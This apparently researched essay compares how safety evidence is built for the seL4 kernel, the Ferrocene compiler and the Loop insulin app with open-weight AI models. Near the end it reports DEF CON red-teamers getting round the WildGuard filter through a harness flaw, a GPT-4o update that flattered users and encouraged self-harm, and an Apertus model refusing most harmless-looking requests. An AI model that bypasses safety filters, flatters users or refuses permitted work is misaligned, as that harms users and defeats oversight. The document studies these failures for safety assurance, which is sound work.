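In July 2026 one of these assumptions turned out to be false. A program could crash the whole system by requesting a cache clean for a page of memory that was no longer in use, because the kernel did not check for this. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates the fault as critical and says that it affected all earlier versions on certain 32-bit Arm configurations, including verified ones. The theorem was still true, because correct cache operations were one of its assumptions. But if the kernel crashed, someone standing in front of the robot would depend on a separate watchdog to apply the brake.

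However, reviewers can use a list of assumptions to decide where to look, and searching a few thousand lines known to be unproved is a much smaller job than searching all of Linux. For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting several of the problems fixed.

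### How the proof keeps up with the code

Anyone may propose a change to seL4, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Pull Requests*, a change that breaks the proof cannot enter the main version until someone has repaired the proof. An automatic check first determines whether the change alters verified code. If it does, the old proof may still work when run through the prover. If it doesn't work, the contributor can update the proof, ask the verification team for help or, for a large change, talk to the seL4 Foundation about finding money or volunteers.

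A Linux integrator has to work out which safety requirements a patch affects, but seL4's prover finds the proof steps that no longer hold. Contributors also can't leave a function out of the proof by accident. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, the proof fails if the kernel can call any code that has neither a proof nor a stated assumption. Verification makes development slow. The time-control version took years to verify, and few people can do the work.

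The seL4 Foundation raises funds, oversees technical decisions and publishes official releases with statements of what the proofs cover. It also protects the seL4 name to stop companies selling an altered, unproved kernel as seL4. The foundation used to be part of the Linux Foundation and is now a Swiss association. Government bodies such as the British National Cyber Security Centre and the American defence research agency DARPA pay for much of the verification.

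The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* explains that ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for ASIL C and D but requires only the specification to be formal, so testing against that specification would be enough. In this respect seL4 far exceeds the standard. To certify a product, its maker still needs the rest of a safety case, including a hazard analysis and a safety manual. Kry10, whose operating system runs on seL4, has written such a manual as a step towards certified products. The carmaker NIO has shipped seL4 in electric cars since 2024.

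Rules written for ordinary software can put formally verified software at a disadvantage. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the foundation's chief executive, June Andronick, describes a draft European security standard for operating systems that at first didn't mention formal verification. A formally verified kernel would still have needed weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors that its proof already rules out. The drafters have accepted Andronick's additions, but the standard is not yet final.

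### Ferrocene: qualifying a tool

A compiler translates programmers' source code into instructions for a processor. It doesn't run in the finished product, but a fault in it can put an error into the product that no review of the source code would reveal. IEC 61508 places such tools in T3, its most demanding class for development tools. Tool qualification means showing that engineers can rely on a particular version of a tool for a stated use at a stated integrity level.

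Ferrous Systems, a company in Berlin, qualified the existing open-source Rust compiler instead of writing its own. The company's *Introducing the Ferrocene Language Specification* calls this work "primarily an exercise in documentation". The main missing document was a specification, because Rust's existing reference material lacked the structure that an assessor expects. Ferrous Systems wrote one with AdaCore, a company experienced in safety certification. The specification numbers its statements so that engineers can link each one to tests.

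Ferrocene's specification has a different purpose from seL4's. It describes what the compiler already does, and Ferrous Systems says it will change the specification if the two differ. Checking the compiler against this specification alone would therefore be circular, but the tests that the Rust developers wrote over many years to record what they meant the compiler to do provide an independent check. The specification lets users know which behaviour they can count on and makes it easier to notice when a later version behaves differently.

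Gilcher and Bovensiepen (2024) report that the Rust compiler was already very well tested and that its developers' processes suited high-assurance work. Ferrocene therefore keeps the upstream compiler and test suite and only adds to them. One addition is support for particular processors, such as 64-bit Arm chips without an operating system (Eclipse Foundation slides, 2023). The Rust project supplies a compiler for these chips but may not test it automatically, whereas a failure on them blocks a Ferrocene release.

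Ferrocene stays close to upstream Rust, which makes it easier to keep up with new versions. TÜV SÜD issued the first certificate in October 2023, for a release based on Rust 1.68, which was then about seven months old. Release 26.02.0 includes Rust 1.91 and 1.92, according to eeNews Europe. The Rust Project has also taken over the specification and, in *Adopting the FLS* (2025), promised to consider the burden large changes would place on companies that use it for qualification.

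The Ferrocene compiler is qualified for ASIL D under ISO 26262, SIL 3 under IEC 61508 and Class C, the highest class, under the medical standard IEC 62304. Ferrous Systems had listed SIL 4 for release 24.11, but in its December 2025 announcement it lists SIL 3 and says only that it supports customers working towards SIL 4. A buyer who needs SIL 4 should therefore read the certificate.

Part of Rust's core library, which provides basic functions for programs, is separately certified to SIL 2, and release 26.02.0 added ASIL B. These levels are lower than the compiler's. Unlike the compiler, the library runs inside the product.

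### Why a compiler is easier than a kernel

A compiler reads files, writes the program that goes into the product, and stops. The same input should give the same output every time, so a tester can save a small piece of Rust code with its expected result and repeat the test on every new version. A kernel's behaviour also depends on timing and on what else is running, so a tester can't easily reproduce the conditions of a failure.

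Engineers may also catch a compiler's mistakes, such as a mistranslated stopping function, when they test the finished robot, before anyone is in danger. But a kernel fault that appears after 49 days of running happens in the hall, with people nearby. The manufacturer can also freeze the compiler without leaving the robot open to attack, because the compiler isn't on the robot, where attackers could reach it.

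The seL4 Foundation quotes a study that tested compilers on random C code generated by a program called Csmith. The study found wrong translations in every compiler tested except CompCert, which has its own correctness proof and produced none in six years of processor time. The seL4 developers chose to prove that each compiled kernel matches its source, which removes the need to trust the compiler. This is practical for 10,000 lines of very regular code but would be hard for most products, so qualifying the compiler remains the usual choice.

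### Checking the evidence without trusting its author

Anyone can download the seL4 proofs and check them with the program Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle accepts a step only if it follows from a small core of logical rules, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. Authors can skip a step by writing "sorry", but an outsider can search for the word. The check either passes or fails, whereas the confidence scores in Codethink's framework depend on experts' judgement.

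This would have made an attack like the one on xz harder. If a trusted contributor to seL4 altered the verified code so that one program could write to another's memory, the proof would fail. The attacker would have to hide the change in unproved code, such as the boot code, or weaken the specification, and only human reviewers could catch either. Anyone can rerun the Rust tests, but they offer less protection because a compiler could pass every test and still mistranslate one particular program.

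In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software, including encryption and secure network protocols, and used a proving tool to check whether the code was acceptable. The tool checked 49,280 conditions, and supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. But for most of the software, the proofs established only that it would not fail with errors such as reading past the end of a list, so it could still encrypt a message wrongly. Some defects were found only through tests with known answers, attempts to communicate with other software, or human review.

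Trust in the author therefore matters less, but only for the specified properties. Somebody still has to read the specification and judge whether it requires the right things. Heiser points out that no proof can settle this, because people's expectations are informal.

### A correct component in an unsafe product

One objection is that people can build a dangerous machine from correct parts. If the robot's maker gives a logging program permission to write to the steering application's memory, seL4 will correctly allow it, and the robot may cross the line. In the abstract of a talk on seL4, Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, says more generally that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable.

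The objection is right, but it applies equally to components without a proof, and a proof makes the maker's task more definite. The security theorems state which permissions the maker must not grant. On some processors, a verified program can configure the system at start-up so that the permissions match a written description. The maker still has to check, without help from the proof, that the description suits the robot, that the brakes work and that half a metre is far enough.

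### Why a language model has no such specification

A kernel accepts a limited set of requests, and engineers can define the correct result of each, whereas a general-purpose language model accepts any text. Some AI developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, but these use words such as "harmful" that no one has defined mathematically. The same explanation of a poison may help a doctor or a murderer, so the text alone doesn't determine whether giving it was correct. Reproducible training doesn't help define correct behavior, since it only shows how a model was made.

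Researchers can prove narrower properties of neural networks, such as language models. One common property is that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Suppose a tiny network takes the brightness of two pixels, x and y, and reports a person if max(0, 2x − y) − max(0, y − x) is above zero. For an image with x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, let each value vary by up to 0.05. Then 2x − y lies between 0.65 and 0.95, while y − x is always negative, so the second term is zero. The score is therefore at least 0.65, and the network reports a person for every image in this range, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

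In larger networks, these ranges widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything, so researchers use more exact methods that need far more computing time. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for such tools, held its sixth round in 2025. Its tasks include showing that a network's output stays within set limits for a defined range of inputs. This kind of task suits a controller with a few sensors much better than a chatbot. A successful proof shows only that the answer stays the same, not that a person is there. It also holds only for one set of weights, so anyone who trains the network further has to run the proof again.

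## Loop: a patient-built insulin controller that reached the regulator

Engineers can specify exactly what an insulin controller should calculate, but only experience with patients can show whether the resulting dose is right for a particular person on a particular day. People with diabetes wrote such software for themselves and collected that experience, and one version eventually passed a regulator's review.

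In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients inject it or wear a pump. Too much insulin can cause confusion, unconsciousness or death, and too little leads to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also kill. Before companies sold automated systems, patients who wore a pump and a glucose sensor had to work out every adjustment themselves, including at night.

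According to The Hospitalist (2022), Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that linked the two devices, and in 2015 they made the code open source as OpenAPS. A later app, AndroidAPS, runs the OpenAPS algorithm on Android phones. Loop, which Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed in 2015, runs on an iPhone and uses its own algorithm.

### How Loop chooses a dose

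Loop takes a sensor reading every five minutes and predicts the user's glucose over the next six hours. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 5. The user is at 150, with 2 units of insulin still to take effect and 10 grams of carbohydrate still to absorb. The prediction is 150 − (2 × 50) + (10 × 5) = 100, a healthy level, so Loop does not adjust the pump. Loop also corrects the prediction for the recent trend in the readings and for errors in its earlier predictions.

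If the user entered the 10 grams but never ate them, glucose is falling toward a dangerously low 50. Loop can stop the pump once the readings fall faster than predicted, but it can't remove the 2 units of insulin already in the body.

Tidepool, a non-profit organisation in California, later took a version of Loop to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to its summary for the FDA, which Innolitics reprints, the app suspends insulin and recommends no further dose if the current reading or any predicted value is below a "glucose safety limit", which the user can set between 67 and 110 mg/dL. For predictions more than three hours ahead, the threshold rises, reaching the middle of the user's target range at six hours. The prescription also caps the background rate of insulin and the size of a single dose.

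Loop works mostly by temporarily raising or lowering the pump's background insulin rate. If the phone or the connection fails, the pump can return to its programmed rate, as it worked before the user had Loop. Switching the pump off would be a worse fallback, because a person without insulin becomes ill within hours.

### The user as maker

Loop's developers publish source code and instructions instead of a finished app. If they had distributed a finished app, they would probably have been supplying an unauthorised medical device. Each user compiles the code, installs the result on a phone and enters the settings. The user therefore takes on the integrator's role in safety standards, choosing the version, pump and sensor and deciding whether the combination is safe. In engineering terms the user is the maker, whether or not they meet a legal definition of manufacturer such as the EU's. But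 users can compile the code by following instructions without understanding or reviewing it.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) explains that Loop at first worked only with certain Medtronic pumps, because these accepted insecure remote commands. After months of testing, the developers added support for the Omnipod pump in April 2019. A small radio device called a RileyLink passes messages between phone and pump. Anyone can download the code without registering, so the estimate of up to 9,000 Loop users is based on RileyLink orders.

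Most of Loop's risk falls on the person who chose to take it, or on that person's child, whereas a modified AI model can injure strangers.

### Outcomes for users

Lum and colleagues followed 558 people in the United States, aged 1 to 71, through their first six months on Loop, without giving them guidance on how to use it. Average time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 67% to 73%, a gain of about an hour and a half a day. The rate of severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person needs someone else's help, was 18.7 events per 100 person-years, compared with 181 per 100 person-years in the three months before the study. The researchers attributed one of the 51 severe events during the study to Loop.

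That tenfold drop probably overstates Loop's effect. Participants reported the earlier events from memory, while the researchers checked each later one against a definition. Some people may also have started using Loop after an unusually bad few months and would have improved anyway. Tidepool's summary also includes a comparison with a registry of clinic patients, which shows a much smaller difference. In the first three months of the study, 5% of Loop users had a severe event, compared with 6% of the registry patients over three months.

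The study had no control group, and 70% of the participants who reported their income had household incomes of at least $100,000 a year. The researchers also excluded 241 of the 799 new users who had enrolled, mostly because those users supplied too little data, so the results don't show whether Loop worked badly for any of them.

A randomised trial called CREATE, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), avoids most of these problems. It assigned 44 patients to a modified AndroidAPS with the OpenAPS algorithm, which Lewis co-created, and 53 to a pump and sensor without the automated system. Over 24 weeks, time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the first group and fell from 58% to 55% in the second. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 19), or more than three hours a day. Nobody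 in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

CREATE provides strong evidence of benefit but little evidence about rare harm. Forty-four people over 24 weeks amount to about 20 person-years. By the 3/T rule used for operating hours, zero events in that time are compatible with a true rate of up to 15 per 100 person-years, not far below the rate in the Loop study. The trial also compared automation with no automation, rather than open-source software with a commercial product.

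The studies that compare open-source systems with commercial ones are observational. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes to a commercial hybrid* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) found similar results for young people in British Columbia on open-source systems and on a commercial one. *Are all HCL systems the same?*, a registry study of children, found that AndroidAPS users had the highest median time in range, at 78%, but spent 5.2% of their time with low glucose, compared with 2.9% and 2.5% on two commercial systems.

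Results for one open-source system don't carry over to another, either. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* describes a test in which no meals were entered into the software. AndroidAPS kept the pigs' glucose in range 58% of the time and Loop 35%, so CREATE can't substitute for a trial of Loop. The test doesn't show that Loop is a poor controller for its users, who normally enter their meals.

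### The overdose behind the 2019 warning

In May 2019, while Lum and colleagues were still enrolling participants, the FDA warned patients against using unauthorised diabetes devices and against combining devices not intended to work together. It cited one patient who needed medical attention after an insulin overdose. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019), the patient's sensor was authorised, but an unauthorised device received its signal and used its own algorithm to convert it into a glucose value. An unauthorised automated dosing system then used that value.

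The patient survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019). The FDA told the newspaper that it has generally approved the individual parts of do-it-yourself systems, but that nobody has tested or cleared them for use together.

The cause remained uncertain. Medtech Insight's *QUOTED. 22 May 2019. US FDA* (2019) reproduces the agency's statement that either the sensor values were wrong or the dosing software misread the signal. The FDA's announcement doesn't name the software, so the case isn't evidence against Loop in particular, and a single report can't show how often such accidents happen. But the case does expose a weakness that good average outcomes can't make up for: the fault may have been in how the two components worked together, and no manufacturer was responsible for the combination or had a duty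 to find out what went wrong.

### What Tidepool had to add

Good outcomes alone could not get Loop cleared, because the FDA clears a defined device from a named applicant. Loop had neither until Tidepool supplied both. According to DiMe's *Tidepool's Regulatory Journey*, Tidepool began work in 2018 on a regulated app for people who didn't know how to build their own. The FDA had just started to review pumps, sensors and dosing software separately so that patients could combine them. Dosing software cleared this way is much like an element out of context, and Tidepool could apply for clearance before it had a pump to sell the software with.

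Tidepool had to show that its app, Tidepool Loop, was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, and it chose Control-IQ, made by the pump maker Tandem, for the comparison. It also took on the duties of a legal manufacturer, which include reporting injuries to the FDA and running a quality system, under which the company reviews, approves and records every design change and corrects faults. Tidepool planned how it and the makers of pumps and sensors would decide who investigates each complaint.

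The rest of the work resembles the evidence that other safety standards require:

- Tidepool analysed the hazards and traced each identified risk to a design measure that controls it.
- It ran more than 2,900 automated tests on every build.
- It listed every software component with its version and whether anyone still supported it, including open-source code of the kind that IEC 62304 calls software of unknown provenance.
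- It watched 51 trained participants use the app in simulated conditions, to check that they could do so safely.

Tidepool also narrowed the permitted use. Its app was for people aged six and over who had type 1 diabetes and a prescription. They had to use one of two insulins and a Dexcom G6 sensor, with a glucose target between 87 and 180 mg/dL.

The clinical evidence came from the community. Tidepool submitted the observational study of Loop users, arguing that its app used the same algorithm with added safety limits. But only 175 of the 872 new and existing users in the full study were old enough, used the right insulin and kept their settings within Tidepool's limits at least 90% of the time. These 175 people had 23 severe hypoglycaemic events in six months, one of which was related to Loop. Their rate of 42 events per 100 person-years was well below the 192 they reported from before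 they started using Loop, but almost twice the rate among all new users over a year. The group is too small to tell whether the difference is meaningful.

The FDA accepted the data but was still unsure how the app would perform in the wider population, and planned to order a further study after launch. It also reviewed Tidepool's procedures for adding new pumps and sensors, so changes that follow those procedures need no new clearance. The FDA approved a process, as exida did for Codethink, but for a much narrower range of changes and with acceptance criteria set in advance.

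The FDA received the application on 17 December 2020 and cleared it on 23 January 2023, 767 days later, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689*. Tidepool has published many of the documents, including its analysis of how users might make dangerous mistakes, so other developers can learn from them. Commercial companies, by contrast, keep their dosing algorithms secret, a practice that an abstract listed by Stanford Health Care criticises.

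### A cleared app without a pump

Tidepool could not distribute its app until a pump met the agreed criteria, and at first none did. DiabetesWise reports that Medtronic and Tidepool abandoned their joint project in 2023, and that Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, was devoting its resources to its own products. In March 2024, almost 14 months after clearance, Tidepool Loop was still not on sale.

DEKA, an engineering company in New Hampshire, solved the problem by rewriting Tidepool Loop in another programming language and building it into its own pump. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how DEKA ran both versions through about a million simulated days and got equivalent results on 99.76% of them. DEKA attributed the differences on the other roughly 2,400 days to rounding, which occasionally pushed a value across a threshold. The simulations show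 that the two programs behave alike, but don't establish that either is safe. For evidence of safety, DEKA relied on Tidepool's clinical study, and the FDA again planned to order a study after launch.

RegDataLab's *510(k) K234055* reports that the review of DEKA's version took 82 days, about a ninth of the time Tidepool's took. Letters from the FDA (2025, 2026) show that one later submission for the pump system took five days and another took 27.

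Sequel Med Tech sells the system as twiist, which is now available across the United States (HME News, *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide*). The American Diabetes Association lists compatible sensors from three manufacturers. In October, Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discussed a new clearance for type 2 diabetes. Tidepool offers its software only through companies that license and distribute it. Patients can therefore get a regulated system derived from Loop, but not yet Tidepool's planned phone app, which was to work with pumps from many makers.

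### The code outside the clearance

The community's software has kept changing, and none of these clearances covers it. Hejla and colleagues' study includes users of iAPS, another open-source app, alongside Loop and AndroidAPS. DEKA's software works only with pumps and sensors that the company has validated, but people who compile their own app can change any such restriction. Many have reasons to want that freedom, since four-fifths of the participants in Tidepool's study were too young for the cleared app, used a different insulin or preferred settings that it doesn't allow.

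Loop users also have to manage their own updates. When Tandem had to correct its Mobi pump in 2025, it could tell affected customers which three software versions needed the correction, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*. Loop's developers can fix the public code and post a warning, but they have no complete list of users to notify, and each user has to rebuild the app before the fix takes effect.

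## AI models developed in the open

Developers of open AI models, like Loop's developers, can't make sure that a correction reaches every user, even if they release their training data and code along with the weights. But the data and code give an assessor evidence that the weights alone can't provide, and some of these projects have a clearer chain of responsibility than Linux does.

### Who decides, who tests and who repairs

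BLOOM, a language model from 2022, is most like Linux in the number of people involved. According to *BLOOM* (2022), more than 1,200 people registered with BigScience, the collaboration behind the model, and hundreds contributed directly to something the project released. A French agency granted the project time on a public supercomputer, and working groups divided the research under a shared ethical charter.

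BigScience was never incorporated, so it could not sign off on its model, BLOOM, as a manufacturer would. Its researchers tested BLOOM for social stereotypes, and the model's licence restricted how people may use it. But *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes BigScience as a year-long workshop coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, and a workshop that has ended can't investigate new faults. Having many contributors also mattered less than it does for Linux. A kernel maintainer can often trace a fault to one person's change, whereas BigScience's members prepared a single training run together. Their retrospective, *BigScience* (2022), acknowledges that a significantly smaller group could have trained a multilingual model.

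Today's best-known fully open models come from research institutions. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, develops OLMo and has published its training data, code, logs and intermediate versions since the first release, described in *OLMo* (2024). *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes a safety programme in which staff from the institute and the non-profit UL Research Institutes judge reported faults and change the model's documentation.

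The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the Apertus project with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists three researchers as the project's leads. A safety and security lead recommends whether to release each candidate model, based on a review that includes misuse tests. The project also collects fault reports from companies that run the model.

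OLMo and Apertus therefore have identifiable developers, although these lose control of the weights on release like any others.

### Training on other people's computers

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect, an American company, trained on hardware from 30 independent computing providers on three continents. Prime Intellect ran the project, so one organisation could still be held responsible.

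*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system that checks whether contributors did the computation assigned to them and whether the weights arrived intact, because a careless or dishonest contributor could return false results. These checks protect the training run, but they don't test how the finished model behaves. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 from an open-weight model by Alibaba, so even a complete record of the company's work would cover only the last part of the model's training. The company later trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster.

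Other projects let anyone join. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained this way, using a reward scheme to encourage honest contributions. *Agora* (2026), by Pluralis Research, describes a smaller model trained over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips. Each participant held only one section of the model, and nobody ever had all the weights.

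If the sections stay separate, nobody can download the model and alter it in private, as they can with open weights, so the group keeps some control after release. However, no participant can test the whole model without the others' cooperation, and with so many developers, as with Linux, it is unclear who would answer for it.

### What full release lets an assessor check

The Linux Foundation's *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) separates two qualities that people often confuse. Completeness is how much of the development material is available, and openness is whether the licences let others use it freely. The lowest of the framework's three classes, Open Model, requires the final weights and basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training and testing, and Open Science adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

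Each component supports a different claim in an assurance case:

| Component | What an assessor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Whether a product contains the version the developer tested | What went into the weights |
| Test code and data | Whether the reported scores are right | How the model behaves in other situations |
| Training data | Whether it includes a particular document | What the model learned from it |
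| Training code | Whether a similar run gives a similar model | Whether the published weights came from that run |
| Checkpoints | At which stage a behaviour appeared | Why it appeared |

The classes grade what a developer publishes, so a model could reach the highest one and still be dangerous.

Checkpoints can help trace a model's behavior to a stage of its training, as Apertus shows. Xu and colleagues gave the smaller Apertus model requests that look harmful but are mostly harmless. It refused 3.6% of them after the first stage of fine-tuning, 7.6% after the second, and 79% after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Some of the requests did deserve a refusal, but the comparison clearly shows that preference training made the model so cautious. Outsiders can repeat the comparison because the project published a checkpoint for each stage. The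 developers of OLMo also publish checkpoints for each stage, and researchers unconnected with the institute use them. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to dialects, lists the exact version of each checkpoint it used.

Repeating the whole training process is much harder. Xu and colleagues put the main training stages of Apertus 1.5 at roughly 2 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Those stages also start from the weights of version 1.0, which took far more energy to train. A second run wouldn't produce identical weights, because large clusters add numbers in varying order and the rounding errors differ. An assessor therefore can't check a large model the way a software engineer can check a program, by rebuilding it from source and comparing the result with the released file. That check would expose an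 altered release like the one that carried the xz backdoor.

### Why the recipe doesn't predict the behaviour

Unlike version 1.0, Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its maker, particularly in languages with little training data. The developers checked the data from the later training stages and found nothing that conveyed another company's identity. They suspect that text written by other AI models passed on the behavior through patterns that a search for names would miss.

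So even people who had all the data and had written the code could neither predict a simple fault nor fully explain it afterwards. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say there is still no practical theory for predicting which capabilities emerge in the most advanced models. They also ask whether a model could acquire dangerous abilities from data that a safety filter had approved. Searching the data can therefore support a claim that the developer left out certain documents, but supporting a claim that the model lacks a certain ability requires testing the model itself.

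Documentation can also get worse from one version to the next. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the public summaries of training data that developers write for the EU. It gave the first Apertus summary an A and an A+, but AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* gives the new one a C and a C+. The datasets are still public, so an assessor can examine them directly, but that takes more work.

### One model and its 146 descendants

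Most shared models are modified versions of someone else's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which models were derived from which among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 146 recorded descendants.

Eighteen models were derived directly from IBM's model. Five were fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular purpose. The other 13 were quantised, or compressed by storing the model's weights less precisely. Only two of the fine-tuned models had further models derived from them, but the family still reached five generations.

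Tests of IBM's original model don't show how any of these descendants behaves. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when its purpose is harmless, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse fine-tuned models without repeating the original safety training. Compression can cause faults too. OnPrem.ai, which tested Apertus before release, found that storing the model's weights and intermediate values in 8 bits made almost no difference, but storing one part of the smaller model in 4 bits produced invalid numbers instead of scores for the next word.

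Developers also merge models, often by averaging their weights. A merged model has at least two parents, and an assessor would have to examine the history of each. The Granite family contains no merges.

### Where the family records fail

Family trees of AI models rely on what people declare when they upload a model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that uploaders had declared a base model for 29.6% of them and training datasets for 7.1%. Some models without a declared base model were trained from scratch, so the 29.6% figure doesn't show how many derived models lack a record.

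*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the text of model cards, the pages that describe models and their limits, for the name of the parent model that each model was built from. The search identified the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 cases in which the parent was known. It left out a separate field in which uploaders can declare the base model, so a person with the full card would do better.

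About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card. Over successive generations of modified models, cards tended to become shorter and rely more on automatic text, and licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes contrary to the parent model's terms. Some developers have tried to prevent this by contract. BigCode, a collaboration that made a model for writing software, requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on similar restrictions and provide a card at least as good, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). Somebody still has to notice breaches and enforce the licence.

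Researchers can also infer from the weights whether models are related. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, watermarks (hidden marks that identify a model), and cryptographic records that could prove how a developer trained a model. Tests on weights could identify an undocumented parent model, but they would not reveal what data someone used for fine-tuning or whether anyone tested the result.

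### Why a correction stops at the base model

If a developer finds a fault in a model and publishes corrected weights, the release does not fix a copy that a company has already fine-tuned. That copy is a separate file containing the old weights as modified by the company's fine-tuning.

The company could add the correction to its own model, giving W + F + C. But the developer worked out C for the original model, and the effect of changing one weight depends on all the others. F might weaken or cancel the correction, so the company would have to test the result. A Linux distributor can assess an upstream fix more easily, because an engineer can read the changed lines and see what they do.

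Compression and merging can also erase or weaken a correction to a model's weights. If a compressed copy can store only multiples of 0.1, it rounds a weight of 0.52 to 0.5. A correction that raises the weight to 0.54 is lost, because 0.54 also rounds to 0.5. Averaging a corrected model with an uncorrected one keeps only half of the correction.

Adapters are a partial exception. An adapter is a small file of changes that a program applies to a base model, so a user can switch to the corrected base and keep the adapter. However, the developer trained the adapter on the old base, so the new combination also needs testing.

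Even simple fixes spread slowly. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 models that a public database had flagged as unsafe. One was a popular model that classifies text as positive or negative, stored in a file format that can run hidden commands when someone loads it. Only four of its 24 recorded fine-tuned descendants had moved to a safer format. Fixes that require retraining will probably spread even more slowly, since changing the format doesn't require it.

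A public warning didn't stop people from using the flagged models either. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of them in the public code of 5,040 projects. Some of those references are only for software tests, but they found no code that checked where a model came from in the recurring patterns of use.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw a bad version. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

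The Apertus project can partly remedy one kind of fault, the appearance of personal data in its model's answers. When people ask the project to delete their data, it adds the requests to a filter file that removes the data from the answers. The use policy, quoted in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus*, strongly advises users to download the filter every six months, but the deletion works only for users who do so.

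### Did outsiders' discoveries reach users?

Supporters of open source often argue that software is safer when many people examine it, because somebody will notice each fault. The best-documented test of this idea on a fully open model took place in August 2024, when 495 people at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, looked for flaws in OLMo. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 in prizes.

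A flaw meant a departure from the documentation, so the organisers first needed to describe what OLMo was supposed to do. They wrote a deliberately overambitious model card that claimed support for all common uses. A participating policy researcher showed that this seemed to include legal advice, which OLMo gave readily and sometimes made up. The judges changed the card to rule out legal advice.

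Many others found ways around WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and answers. While reviewing their reports, the judges discovered that the event's software was more permissive than they expected. When WildGuard detected a problem, the software asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. As with the insulin overdose, part of the fault was in how someone had combined two components.

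The outsiders found real problems, but the immediate correction was to the card. McGregor and colleagues expect this correction to reduce harm among responsible users, and left improvements to OLMo and WildGuard for later versions. Anyone who already had the weights could still get invented legal advice. McGregor and colleagues also note that a safety case claims safety only for specific uses, whereas this card excludes uses after someone finds them unsafe.

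More reports don't help if nobody has time to check them. Most of the DEF CON reports failed the first review, often because they showed a single bad answer rather than a systematic flaw. AI has made this problem worse for open-source software. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts that curl, a widely used file-transfer program, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports pushed the confirmation rate below 5%. In the paper's experiments, more than 80 AI agents agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular flaw, but a single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

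Outside testing worked better for Apertus 1.5 because much of it took place before release. Fifteen organisations received the weights a month early. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that when the larger model asked another program for information, it could invent the reply instead of waiting for it. OnPrem.ai traced the fault to a wrong setting, the developers corrected it, and OnPrem.ai confirmed the fix in the release candidate. Everyone who downloaded the finished model therefore got the corrected setting, without needing to know about the fault or install an update.

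## What developers can show before releasing weights

A developer can't correct every copy of an open-weight model after release, so most of the evidence in the model's safety case has to exist before anyone downloads the weights. That evidence also has to cover copies that other people will deliberately make more dangerous. A developer can gather this evidence by attacking its own model and measuring the result. It can also train the model so that harmful abilities are hard to add later.

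### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open-weight models have often reported tests of how readily a model refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker will alter before using. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, made altered versions of gpt-oss themselves before the company released it in August 2025.

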